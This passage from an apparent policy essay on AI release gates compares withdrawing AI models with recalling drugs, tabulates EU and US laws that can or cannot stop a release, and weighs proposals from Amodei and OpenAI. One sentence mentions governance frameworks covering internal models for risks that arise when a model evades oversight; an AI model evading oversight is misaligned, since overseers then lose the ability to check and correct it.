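Current follow-up duties are weaker than this. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. But the model can stay on sale while OpenAI decides. Makena showed how long a product can remain available after its confirmatory trial fails if someone has to act to remove it.

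Withdrawing an AI model is technically easier than recalling a drug if customers reach it through the developer's computers. It is practically impossible once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone may have copied them. A developer should therefore require the full evidence before publishing weights. For other models, the danger is that renewal becomes automatic once businesses have built products on them. Customers can prepare if they know the expiry date from the start and have an older model to fall back on.

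### What the law can stop

Amodei and OpenAI both want mandatory rules, but few existing laws can stop a release:

| Rule | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026, lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Yes, within the EU |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires audits | Not by itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires safety disclosures and reports from January 2027 | No |
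| California's SB 53 and auditor registry | Require safety disclosures and identify auditors | No |
| White House accord | Records voluntary promises of internal controls and outside audits | No |

The Commission's power is the only one in the table that resembles the FDA's. But a developer can start selling a model without the Commission's approval, so officials have to find a problem and act on it, much as the FDA does when it withdraws a drug. The developer could also keep the model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere.

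The Decoder describes the three American state measures as transparency bills. Disclosure can still affect a gate, because prosecutors and the public can cite a published criterion that a company ignored. As passed in 2025, California's law also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published framework. The maximum fine is 2% of the cost of a week's delay in the example above, so the fine alone wouldn't persuade a company to wait.

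A developer can also put its strictest promises in a document that the law doesn't cover. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its own policy. OpenAI also has separate documents, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* in some cases covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. An auditor should check a release against both documents and report any difference.

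The White House accord lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but doesn't specify how evaluators should work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that doesn't give anyone the power to enforce it.

Amodei's proposed law would go much further. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block their release, internal use or training if the risks were unacceptable. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane, also asks for mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI's later proposal for common thresholds leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would play.

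### Would development move to less careful firms?

A strict gate at one company may send customers to a less careful rival, and a strict law may favour companies it doesn't cover. Provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, Lawfare reports. Amodei sees this as a way to protect small companies, though some start-ups say the rules burden them anyway. Revenue is an imperfect guide to danger, because a new company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before selling anything. A law meant to stop dangerous releases should also depend on what a model can do or how much computing power was used to train it.

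A common rule for all leading developers would reduce the advantage of being careless. Even without such a rule, a developer can hold a release for a few weeks and keep some of its technical lead, because its researchers can continue working. A strict release gate therefore sets a developer back less than a pause in training would. But a hold on release should also trigger a separate decision about whether employees may keep using the model.
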